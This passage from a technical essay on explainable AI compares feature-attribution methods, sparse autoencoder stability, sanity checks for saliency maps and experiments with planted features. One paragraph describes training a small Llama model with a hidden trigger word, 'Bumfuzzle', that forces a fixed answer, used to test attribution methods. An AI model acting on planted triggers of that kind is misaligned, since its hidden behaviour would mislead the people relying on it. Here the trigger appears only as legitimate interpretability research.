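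| Measure | What it computes | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that the two explanations have in common | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ that is in both and has the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top $k$ that is in both and has the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ that is in both and has the same rank and sign | 0 |
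| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0.7 |

Both explanations have priors and age in their top three, but in opposite order, so feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. Only priors has the same sign in both. If B had ranked priors first and age second, rank agreement would be 2/3 and signed rank agreement 1/3, because the signs for age would still differ.

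Spearman's correlation depends on the differences $d_i$ between each feature's two ranks:

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(1+1+1+1+4)}{5\cdot 24} = 0.6$$

The five features form ten pairs. A and B order three of those pairs differently (priors and age, stay and race, sex and race), so their pairwise rank agreement is 0.7.

These numbers mean little unless they are compared with chance. If B's order were random, feature agreement would average 0.6, rank agreement 0.2, pairwise agreement 0.5 and rank correlation 0. The feature agreement of 2/3 is therefore hardly better than chance, while the rank correlation of 0.6 looks fairly good.

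### Results for tables, news text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used two tables of data: COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, which has twenty for each of 1,000 loan applicants. For text, they trained a network to sort news sentences into four topics, and for images they used ResNet-18, a standard network for recognising objects. They ran the sampling methods until more samples hardly changed the scores. On COMPAS, KernelSHAP tried all 128 combinations of features, which gives exact Shapley values. Little of the disagreement they found is therefore due to random sampling.

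On the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. This is consistent with the methods' mathematics, since the gradient and SmoothGrad measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes, while the other two measure each feature's share of the output.

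Feature agreement on COMPAS was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, partly because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71.

Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has more features to rank. Compared with logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum, neural networks showed similar or stronger disagreement. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder for any method to approximate, so different methods make different errors. Another possible reason, based on the toy models, is that the methods compute different quantities, which can diverge more when features interact even if each is computed correctly.

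On news text, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is very strict, because it counts a word only if both methods give it the same rank. If one method puts an extra word at the top and otherwise keeps the other's order, every remaining word moves down one place and rank agreement is 0, although the two explanations share 10 of their top 11 words. The sentences averaged about 44 words, so random rankings would have a rank agreement of about 0.02 and a feature agreement (the share of top words in common) of about 0.25. The gradient and gradient times input reached a feature agreement of 0.61. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. The methods differed substantially on text, but rank agreement understates how much they had in common.

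The image results included both the strongest and the weakest agreement. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001.

The size of the features is one reason for this contrast. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of an image, based on outlines people had drawn around the objects, while the gradient methods scored single pixels. Two methods can agree on which object matters and still disagree about the pixels inside it. Suppose an image has two pixels on a dog and two on grass. One method gives the dog's pixels 9 and 1 and the grass pixels 2 and 0. The other gives the dog's pixels 1 and 9 and the grass pixels 0 and 2. The rank correlation over pixels is −0.6, but both methods give the dog a total of 10 and the grass a total of 2.

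However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the size of the scored regions, because the methods differ too. LIME and KernelSHAP should give similar scores because both fit a linear model to copies of the image with segments switched off. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed strongly on COMPAS, where every method scored the same seven features. Adding up the pixel scores within each segment, as suggested for the singing detector's blocks, would separate the effect of size from that of method. Similarly, a low correlation across thousands of single points in a spectrogram would not show that two methods disagree about which note or voice mattered.

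### Language networks

An earlier study, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), found that agreement also depends heavily on the network. It applied LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP to two networks, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity on the actual input with its activity on a baseline input. One network was a BiLSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions. The other was DistilBERT, a small transformer, the design that most current language models use.

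They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. For the invented explanations A and B, it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The average correlation between methods was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. If there are no ties, two methods on average put about 71% of word pairs in the same order on the BiLSTM and about 55% on DistilBERT, compared with 50% by chance. These averages exclude comparisons between a method and the SHAP variant built on it. Including those comparisons would have raised the averages.

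The agreement between two methods can differ greatly from one model to another. On short film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a correlation of 0.87 for the older BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. Someone who had tested the two methods only on the BiLSTM might have concluded that they were interchangeable.

Kendall's correlation covers every word, including many that barely affect the output and whose order may be close to arbitrary. This could lower the averages, but it can't fully explain them, because the BiLSTM had fairly high correlations on IMDb film reviews, which are much longer than single sentences.

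Neely and colleagues mainly argued against the common practice of treating a new method's agreement with established methods as evidence that it is faithful. In particular, some researchers had defended or rejected explanations based on attention weights, the numbers in a network that determine how much each word draws on the others, according to how well these explanations correlated with other methods. Neely and colleagues objected that there is no good reason to treat any established method as the standard, and that many rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together make one sentence contradict another, there may be no fact about which word matters more. The correlation between two rankings can measure quality only if one of them is known to be right.

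A method can agree with the others on one task and disagree with them on another. In Krishna and colleagues' study, LIME agreed most with the other methods on tables and news text. But in *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which compares explanations of news article summaries, LIME was the outlier. Its rank correlation with attention was 0.1, compared with 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT.

### Choices within one method

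The same method can also give contradictory explanations when its settings differ. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested this with occlusion. Their network finds flooded areas in satellite radar images, where water usually looks dark. They covered each patch of the image in turn and measured how far the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the flooded area.

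The researchers varied the size and shape of the patches and what replaced them. Large patches had higher scores because they removed more of the image, but they often covered both water and land, so nobody could tell which had caused the change. Segments that followed the outlines in the image kept narrow rivers separate from their banks.

The replacement had an even stronger effect:

- When they filled patches with the lowest value in the image, land looked more important than water. The lowest value resembles water, so each filled patch on land put a false pool into the scene.
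- When they used the average value of land, the result depended on the scene. In some images water supported the prediction, and in others it counted against it.
- When they shuffled the pixels within each patch, the maps highlighted the edges of the water, because shuffling keeps the brightness but destroys the shape.

In one group of images, mostly of wide rivers, replacing pixels with the average value of land gave water positive scores and land negative scores. Shuffling the pixels instead reversed the signs, although the network, images and method were the same. The first test measures the effect of replacing water with land, and the second measures the effect of breaking up the water's texture and outline, but a reader who sees only a coloured map wouldn't know which effect it shows.

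Schlegel and Hänsch then tested faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring patches first and measuring how well the network still found the water. With maps based on the lowest value, performance hardly changed until they had removed at least 60% of the image. With maps based on the average value of land, performance collapsed within the first 10% to 30% in the two groups of images where water scored highest. They concluded that maps are more faithful when water scores highest.

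The test's design partly favours such maps. It replaces water with the average value of land and measures how much water the network still detects, so removing water first almost always causes an early fall. Schlegel and Hänsch also warn that the shuffled maps may score well for the wrong reason. In scenes with small pools, shuffling mixes water and land, and the maps then mark water as important when the network may only have reacted to the broken edges.

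### Models that make the same predictions

Disagreement between methods applied to one model is different from disagreement between explanations of different models. If two models reach the same prediction in different ways, faithful explanations of them should differ.

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) kept the type of explanation fixed and changed the model. The study used four models based on decision trees and one logistic regression, trained them on each of 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP scores on cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. For defendants in the COMPAS dataset whom both models rated as high risk, the tree model XGBoost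 relied most on prior convictions and logistic regression relied most on age.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model. Trees can represent interactions between features and logistic regression cannot, so their SHAP scores differ even when their predictions match. This is plausible, but part of the gap may come from the explanation method. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and such programs can fill in absent features differently. In a repeat on five datasets with LIME for every model, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, although Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximations.

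The study also included a test designed to rule out random variation in training. Explanations of two XGBoost models with different random seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices) had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while those of XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37. But XGBoost makes hardly any random choices with its default settings, which the study used, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical. If so, the test doesn't show how much retraining changes an explanation.

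Neural networks vary between training runs. In another comparison, pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55, and 34.4% of pairs fell below 0.5, compared with 10.0% for pairs of tree models. An explanation of one neural network is therefore a poor guide to what another network of the same kind relies on, even if both make the same prediction. It is an even weaker basis for claims about the world, such as which facts about a person predict reoffending.

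### Newer tools for language models

The same problem occurs with sparse autoencoders, which many researchers now use to study language models. Feature attributions score parts of the input, while a sparse autoencoder breaks down the network's internal activity into a small number of recurring patterns, also called features. Ideally, each pattern corresponds to something a person can name, such as percentages or legal citations.

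The autoencoder is a separate network trained on the activity of the language model. It takes a list of numbers $h$ from one layer and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $z$ says how active each pattern is, and training makes almost all its entries zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one pattern, and $\hat h$ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild $h$ from the few active patterns. The function $\sigma$ sets weak activity to zero.

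In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random seed. If the patterns were the network's own building blocks, both autoencoders should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose counted a pattern as shared if it had a counterpart pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Only 30% of patterns were shared for an autoencoder with about 131,000 patterns on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one on Pythia 160M.

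A pattern found by one autoencoder can look meaningful even when a second autoencoder, trained with a different seed, has no counterpart. One such pattern responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted well when it would be active. A researcher who used only one seed would have had no reason to doubt that this pattern was a basic unit of the model.

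*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. About 52% of the patterns they found reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable patterns but rebuilt the network's activity less accurately.

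The unstable patterns matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the stable patterns, and separately four times as many unstable ones. Removing the unstable patterns did far less damage to the language model's predictions. The unstable patterns also occupied much the same region of the space of possible activity in every run, and the autoencoders divided that region up differently. In three dimensions, for example, the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) cover the same space as

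$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

But no direction in one set has a similarity above 2/3 with any direction in the other, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would match none of them. This explains how two runs can capture the same information with different patterns, although Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable pattern.

Autoencoders were also trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatically written descriptions of the patterns they found could still score well, but few patterns were stable when the training was repeated with different random seeds. Repeating the training can therefore reveal a failure that isn't apparent from a convincing description.

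Later results suggest that the problem has not gone away:

- *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched patterns with suitable design choices. This is encouraging, but an average can hide many patterns without a good match.
- *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) covers a related tool, the transcoder, on the language model Gemma 3 4B. In most settings, more than half of the patterns that two seeds shared were essentially single neurons that already existed in the network. Larger transcoders found few additional stable patterns.
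- *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) concerns diagrams of how patterns influence one another. Matching patterns one to one between seeds recovered 0.22 of a diagram on the study's scale, but letting each pattern correspond to a mixture of several raised this to 0.57.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested a remedy. They pooled patterns from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new autoencoder starting from them. The new autoencoder was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the network's activity almost as well. This method is practical for a research group that has the resources for many training runs.

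People can also ask a language model to explain its own answer, and compare different kinds of self-explanation as they would compare separate methods. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), language models decided whether two database records described the same thing. They then named the most important parts of the records and gave changes that would reverse the decision. For ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama 3.1, the two explanations often pointed to different parts. Claude 4.6 was more consistent, though two consistent explanations can both be wrong.

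### Averaging explanations and training for agreement

Averaging several explanations resolves their disagreement only if they are imperfect estimates of the same thing. In the capped model from the previous section, the gradient is (0, 1) and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (10, 3). Their average, (5, 2), is neither a rate of change nor a share of the output. Taking a majority vote can also fail. The gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad all miss the capped feature's contribution, so the vote would be three to one against integrated gradients.

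In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of ten methods on image networks. They masked the 20 patches that each explanation ranked highest and measured how well the network still classified the images, so a lower score means a better choice of patches. The simple average of the methods did worse than the best single method, scoring 0.37 against 0.34 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 0.57 against 0.52 on images of skin conditions.

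Voting worked better when Xu and colleagues first filtered the explanations. The voting rules assume that each ranking is a noisy copy of one correct ranking, and that large errors are much rarer than small ones. They therefore kept a subset of explanations whose distances from the combined ranking fitted this assumption. With the filter, the Borda count, which gives each patch points for its rank in every explanation, scored 0.31 on ImageNet and 0.49 on the skin images. But on a second ImageNet measure, based on whether masking changed the network's prediction, the best single method still did better than every filtered vote. The filter cannot confirm that a correct ranking exists, because it compares explanations only with their own combination.

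Another approach changes the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks to predict accurately and also to have similar explanations from two methods, the gradient and integrated gradients. Apart from details of scaling, training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big[1 - \mu\, s - (1-\mu)\,p\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $s$ is the correlation between the two methods' rankings, and $p$ is the correlation between their raw scores. A higher $\lambda$ gives agreement more weight, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two correlations.

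On housing data from California, with $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training, for example from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME. The networks lost some accuracy, less than two percentage points in one example on electricity data, but remained more accurate than a linear model.

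The networks also became more nearly linear, which makes sense because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear in another way, agreement hardly improved. Even in a perfectly linear model, such as the toy model $3x_1 + x_2$, rates of change and shares of the output can rank features differently.

Training a network so that explanation methods agree produces a different network, so it doesn't settle which explanation of the original was right. This is acceptable for a developer willing to use the new network, but it doesn't help someone affected by a decision the original network has already made. Herbinger and colleagues' method divides the data into regions and leaves the model unchanged.

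More agreement also does not necessarily mean more faithfulness. Two methods that ignore the model and always list the features in alphabetical order would agree perfectly on all six measures. To check for a less obvious version of this problem, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that were useless for prediction and counted how often one appeared among the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. For SmoothGrad on data from a bank's marketing campaign, the rate fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. The higher agreement therefore did not come from meaningless explanations. But the test only detects credit given to useless features, so two methods could pass it and still put the useful features in the same wrong order.

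## Tests with a known answer, and how explanations mislead

When Schwarzschild and colleagues added useless random features to their data, they knew that any credit those features got was a mistake. Other researchers set up the data or the model so that they also know which features the model relies on, then check whether an explanation identifies those features. Unlike comparisons between methods, such a test can show that an explanation is wrong.

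Some researchers set a network's weights by hand, so they know its rule exactly. Others plant a feature in the training data, such as a mark on most of the dog photographs and few of the cat photographs, and then train a network as usual. The trained network is more realistic, but it may ignore the mark, so the researchers have to confirm that the network uses it, for example by checking whether accuracy falls when they remove the mark. Most of these tests use tables or images, though a few cover singing detectors and speech models.

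Neither design can show how well a method works on an ordinary network, because nobody knows the correct answer for one. Failure on a simple planted case reveals a weakness that may also appear elsewhere, but a method that passes may still fail in other cases.

### Networks built by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, borrowed the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where programmers check one small behaviour at a time. Their hand-built networks each apply one simple rule to a table of numbers:

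- **Weighted sum:** the network multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
- **Cancellation:** a yes-or-no feature wipes out the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature means little if the patient has just taken a drug against fever.
- **Switched weight:** a yes-or-no feature sets how much another feature counts. For example, salary may count for more if a client is older.
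- **Meaningful zero:** a value of 0 changes the output, as a heart rate of 0 should.
- **AND and OR:** the output depends on whether all the features are true, or at least one.

For most tests, Lee and colleagues defined the correct scores by replacing features with 0 and recording how the output changed. For AND and OR, they divided the change equally among the features that would have to flip. The table shows each method's average squared error, so 0 is perfect.

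| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Switched weight | Meaningful zero | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 11.90 | 0.09 | 3.29 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
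| LIME (no penalty) | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Every method in the table solved the weighted sum. The other results depend partly on how Lee and colleagues chose the correct answer. Suppose a client's salary is 1 and its weight is 3 for older clients and 1 for younger ones, so the output for an older client is 3. To get the correct scores, they remove salary first, which lowers the output to 0, so removing age then changes nothing. Salary therefore scores 3 and age scores 0, although the output would fall to 1 if the same client were young. Integrated gradients scores perfectly because it gives age no credit. Exact Shapley values would be 2 for salary and 1 for age, which is a defensible way to share the interaction but counts as an error.

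In the cancellation test, the correct scores come from removing the features in the opposite order. If a temperature reading would add 3 to the output and the drug cancels this, the correct scores are 3 for the temperature and −3 for the drug. Gradient times input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give both features 0 because the gradient is 0 in that part of the network, so their users would not learn that two strong effects had cancelled out. Shapley values would be closer, at 1.5 and −1.5. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values but did much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its linear fit, but it's more likely that KernelSHAP used too few samples, since the fit is exact when it covers every combination of features.

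The test of whether explanation methods detect a meaningful zero has a flaw. Its answer key scores a feature by replacing its value with 0, which changes nothing if the value is already 0. The key therefore gives a score of 0 to the feature the test was designed to detect, so a method can pass without detecting it.

The benchmark is more convincing when there is only one reasonable answer. In another test, a network sorts inputs into classes, and some features add the same amount to every class's score. These features cannot affect the predicted probabilities, so they should get no credit. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, while every other method scored 0. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a popular software library for explanation methods, which applied one step of DeepLIFT's calculation at the wrong layer. With that step corrected, DeepLIFT also scored 0. Comparing the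 methods only with one another would have revealed that DeepLIFT differed without showing that it was wrong.

Results on hand-built networks don't always carry over to trained ones. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the cancellation data, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.18 to 0.06, perhaps because training spreads the cancellation over many units. KernelSHAP's error rose from 0.47 to 0.57. The trained networks had learned the rule imperfectly, so some of the apparent error may come from the networks rather than the explanations.

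The same explanation method can succeed on one language model and fail on another. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model to answer with a single Chinese word whenever the prompt contained "Bumfuzzle", and both did so every time. They trained one version more heavily on this rule, which weakened its other abilities. For that version, removing one word at a time attributed the answer entirely to "Bumfuzzle" (a score of 1.00), while sampled Shapley values scored 0.67 and integrated gradients only 0.04. For the other, more ordinary version, no method scored above 0.08.

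### Comparing a trained network with a random one

Researchers can also test explanations of ordinary networks without knowing the correct scores. An explanation that reflects what a network has learned should change when someone destroys that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests based on this idea.

The parameter test replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. The label test compared the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which memorised more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

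The tests used the image network Inception v3 and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed the parameter test because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Like the method behind the singing detector's saliency map in the opening case, it suppresses negative values as it works back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using a neural network. A developer looking for a fault in the network could therefore see a convincing map that contained no information about the fault.

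With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores no longer matched those of the original scores. The outline stays visible because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their scores stay at 0 whatever the network has learned.

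Later work showed that these tests can mislead too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a digit is often the only thing in its picture. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, but a map for a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else in the picture to respond to, so the similarity between the two maps is not evidence against the method.

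Yona and Greenfeld made pictures that contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its map for a random network looked different. The method also succeeded on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label. They concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. However, their evidence consists mainly of example maps, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye.

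Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the parameter test rewards noise. Adebayo and colleagues had measured the similarity of two maps partly with the structural similarity index, which compares them patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores within a patch of each map, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two sets of scores, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0, which counts as a large change. A method that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would therefore get an excellent result. This may partly explain why the gradient, whose maps are noisy, did so well.

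Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful explanation shouldn't always change completely when a network's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the randomized layers above can't respond to it either, so the lake should stay unimportant. Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one unit is ten times as active as another and both feed a third unit through random weights. If the more active one raises the third unit's input, the less active one raises it by more only about 3% of the time.

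The researchers then replaced the patches that each method scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the parameter test. Some of the researchers had helped develop LRP and so had a stake in this result, but their argument about noise does not depend on that result. They recommended using the parameter test only to check whether an explanation changes at all, not to rank methods that pass.

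The parameter test is still widely used, though researchers have changed how they run it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of faithfulness. In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström et al. (2023) average over samples to reduce the effect of noise, and in another version replace the similarity measure with the increase in the explanation's complexity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the structural similarity index because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's climate and weather systems, also compares maps from different random networks. These maps were more like one another than maps from the trained network and a random one were, so the difference between trained and random networks was not just random variation.

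The choice of similarity measure can still decide the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps from the RISE method before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.999, which suggests that almost nothing changed. But their rank correlation was −0.08, which suggests that the two rankings were almost unrelated. This can happen when all the scores in a map are nearly equal. For example, the maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but rank the two features in opposite order.

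Sarpong and Commey describe passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient. Even the claim that passing is necessary needs care, because a method can fail due to an unsuitable task or similarity measure.

### Features that only cancel noise

An explanation can also mislead when every score is correct, because a model may rely on a feature that has no relation to the answer. Suppose a model uses two microphones to detect whether someone is singing. The microphone near the singer picks up the voice plus any traffic noise, and the one at the window picks up only the traffic. Singing and traffic are each either absent (0) or present (1), and all four combinations are equally likely.

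| Singing | Traffic | Singer's microphone $x_1$ | Window microphone $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

By itself, the window microphone gives no information about singing. Whether it reads 0 or 1, someone is singing half the time. But the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ is always right, because it uses the window microphone to subtract the traffic. Without it, a reading of 1 at the singer's microphone could mean either a voice or a lorry, and the best model would be right only 75% of the time. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

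In the last row of the table, the gradient is (1, −1), so the two microphones have weights of equal size. Gradient times input, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give (2, −1). These four methods agree, but someone who takes their scores as evidence about singing would wrongly conclude that silence at the window is a sign of singing.

The model does use the window microphone. If the microphone's reading changed from 1 to 0, the output would rise from 1 to 2, so an explanation of what the output depends on would be unfaithful if it left the microphone out. But people often use explanations to find features that are related to the answer, such as possible causes of a disease or shortcuts that a model has learned. For this purpose, *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal that a feature should count as important only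 if it is statistically associated with the answer.

The distinction matters when developers act on an explanation. If they removed the window microphone because they took it for a shortcut, accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%. Similarly, Clark and colleagues note that a model might use race or sex only to remove their influence from a prediction of reoffending. Faithfulness tests that remove high-scoring features can't make this distinction, because removing a suppressor also harms the model. Developers can learn more by also checking whether the feature alone is related to the answer.

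### Visible features and useful features

In February 2026, Clark and colleagues tested whether explanations of trained image networks depend on what the networks have learned. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a light, translucent watermark with a logo and text to some of them. They made three versions of the data:

- **Useful watermark:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it.
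- **Useless watermark:** half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- **No watermark:** none of the photographs had it.

For each version, they trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with different random starting weights and divisions of the data. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher dog score than a random cat photograph. Networks trained with the useful watermark scored 0.92 on data like their training data but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so these networks had relied on it. Networks trained with the useless watermark scored 0.89 on both kinds of data.

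Clark and colleagues then explained the networks' outputs for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients) and deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation). They also included two comparisons that do not involve a network: an edge detector and the brightness of the image itself. To measure how much importance each gave the watermark, they calculated

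$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}|\phi_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|\phi_i|}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, $W$ is the set of pixels in the watermark, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the image. A value of 2 means that the average watermark pixel had twice the importance of the average pixel. The table shows the results for cat photographs with the watermark.

| Method | Trained with useful watermark | Trained with useless watermark | Trained without watermark |
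|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Image brightness | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Every method gave the watermark more importance than the average pixel, whether or not it had been useful in training. The values were highest for networks trained without it. When the test photographs had no watermark, the same area usually scored close to 1. Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been useful or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

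In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole images, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one version of the data, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles, so brightness helped to tell the two groups apart. In another, they darkened a quarter of each group and brightened another quarter, so brightness didn't help. In a third, all photographs had a similar spread of brightness. Networks trained on the first version relied heavily on brightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when it was no longer useful.

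The researchers represented each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation, and measured what share of the importance each explanation method gave to lightness. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened photographs and less in darkened ones, regardless of what the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both kinds of photograph, but only when brightness had been a useful clue, as a faithful method should.

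To find out why the watermark scored highly, Clark and colleagues reversed how the computer stored brightness, so that 0 meant white instead of black. The photographs looked the same and the networks worked about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, while deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more. Integrated gradients also gave it less, except for networks trained without watermarks, where there was no clear change.

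The formulas help explain this reversal. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's value, so a light watermark gets large scores when white is stored as 1 and small scores when white is stored as 0. Switching the two values also changes the baseline from a black image to a white one, so the scores measure something different. These effects explain some of the difference between the results for the two ways of storing brightness, but not why what the networks had learned had only a weak effect.

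There are several reasons not to conclude that the scores are independent of the network. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that a score's sign can change even when its size does not. A high score for an unfamiliar watermark may also be partly right. The AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the data with the useful watermark, so the watermark affected their outputs. Finally, the study used only simple convolutional networks and the methods' default settings.

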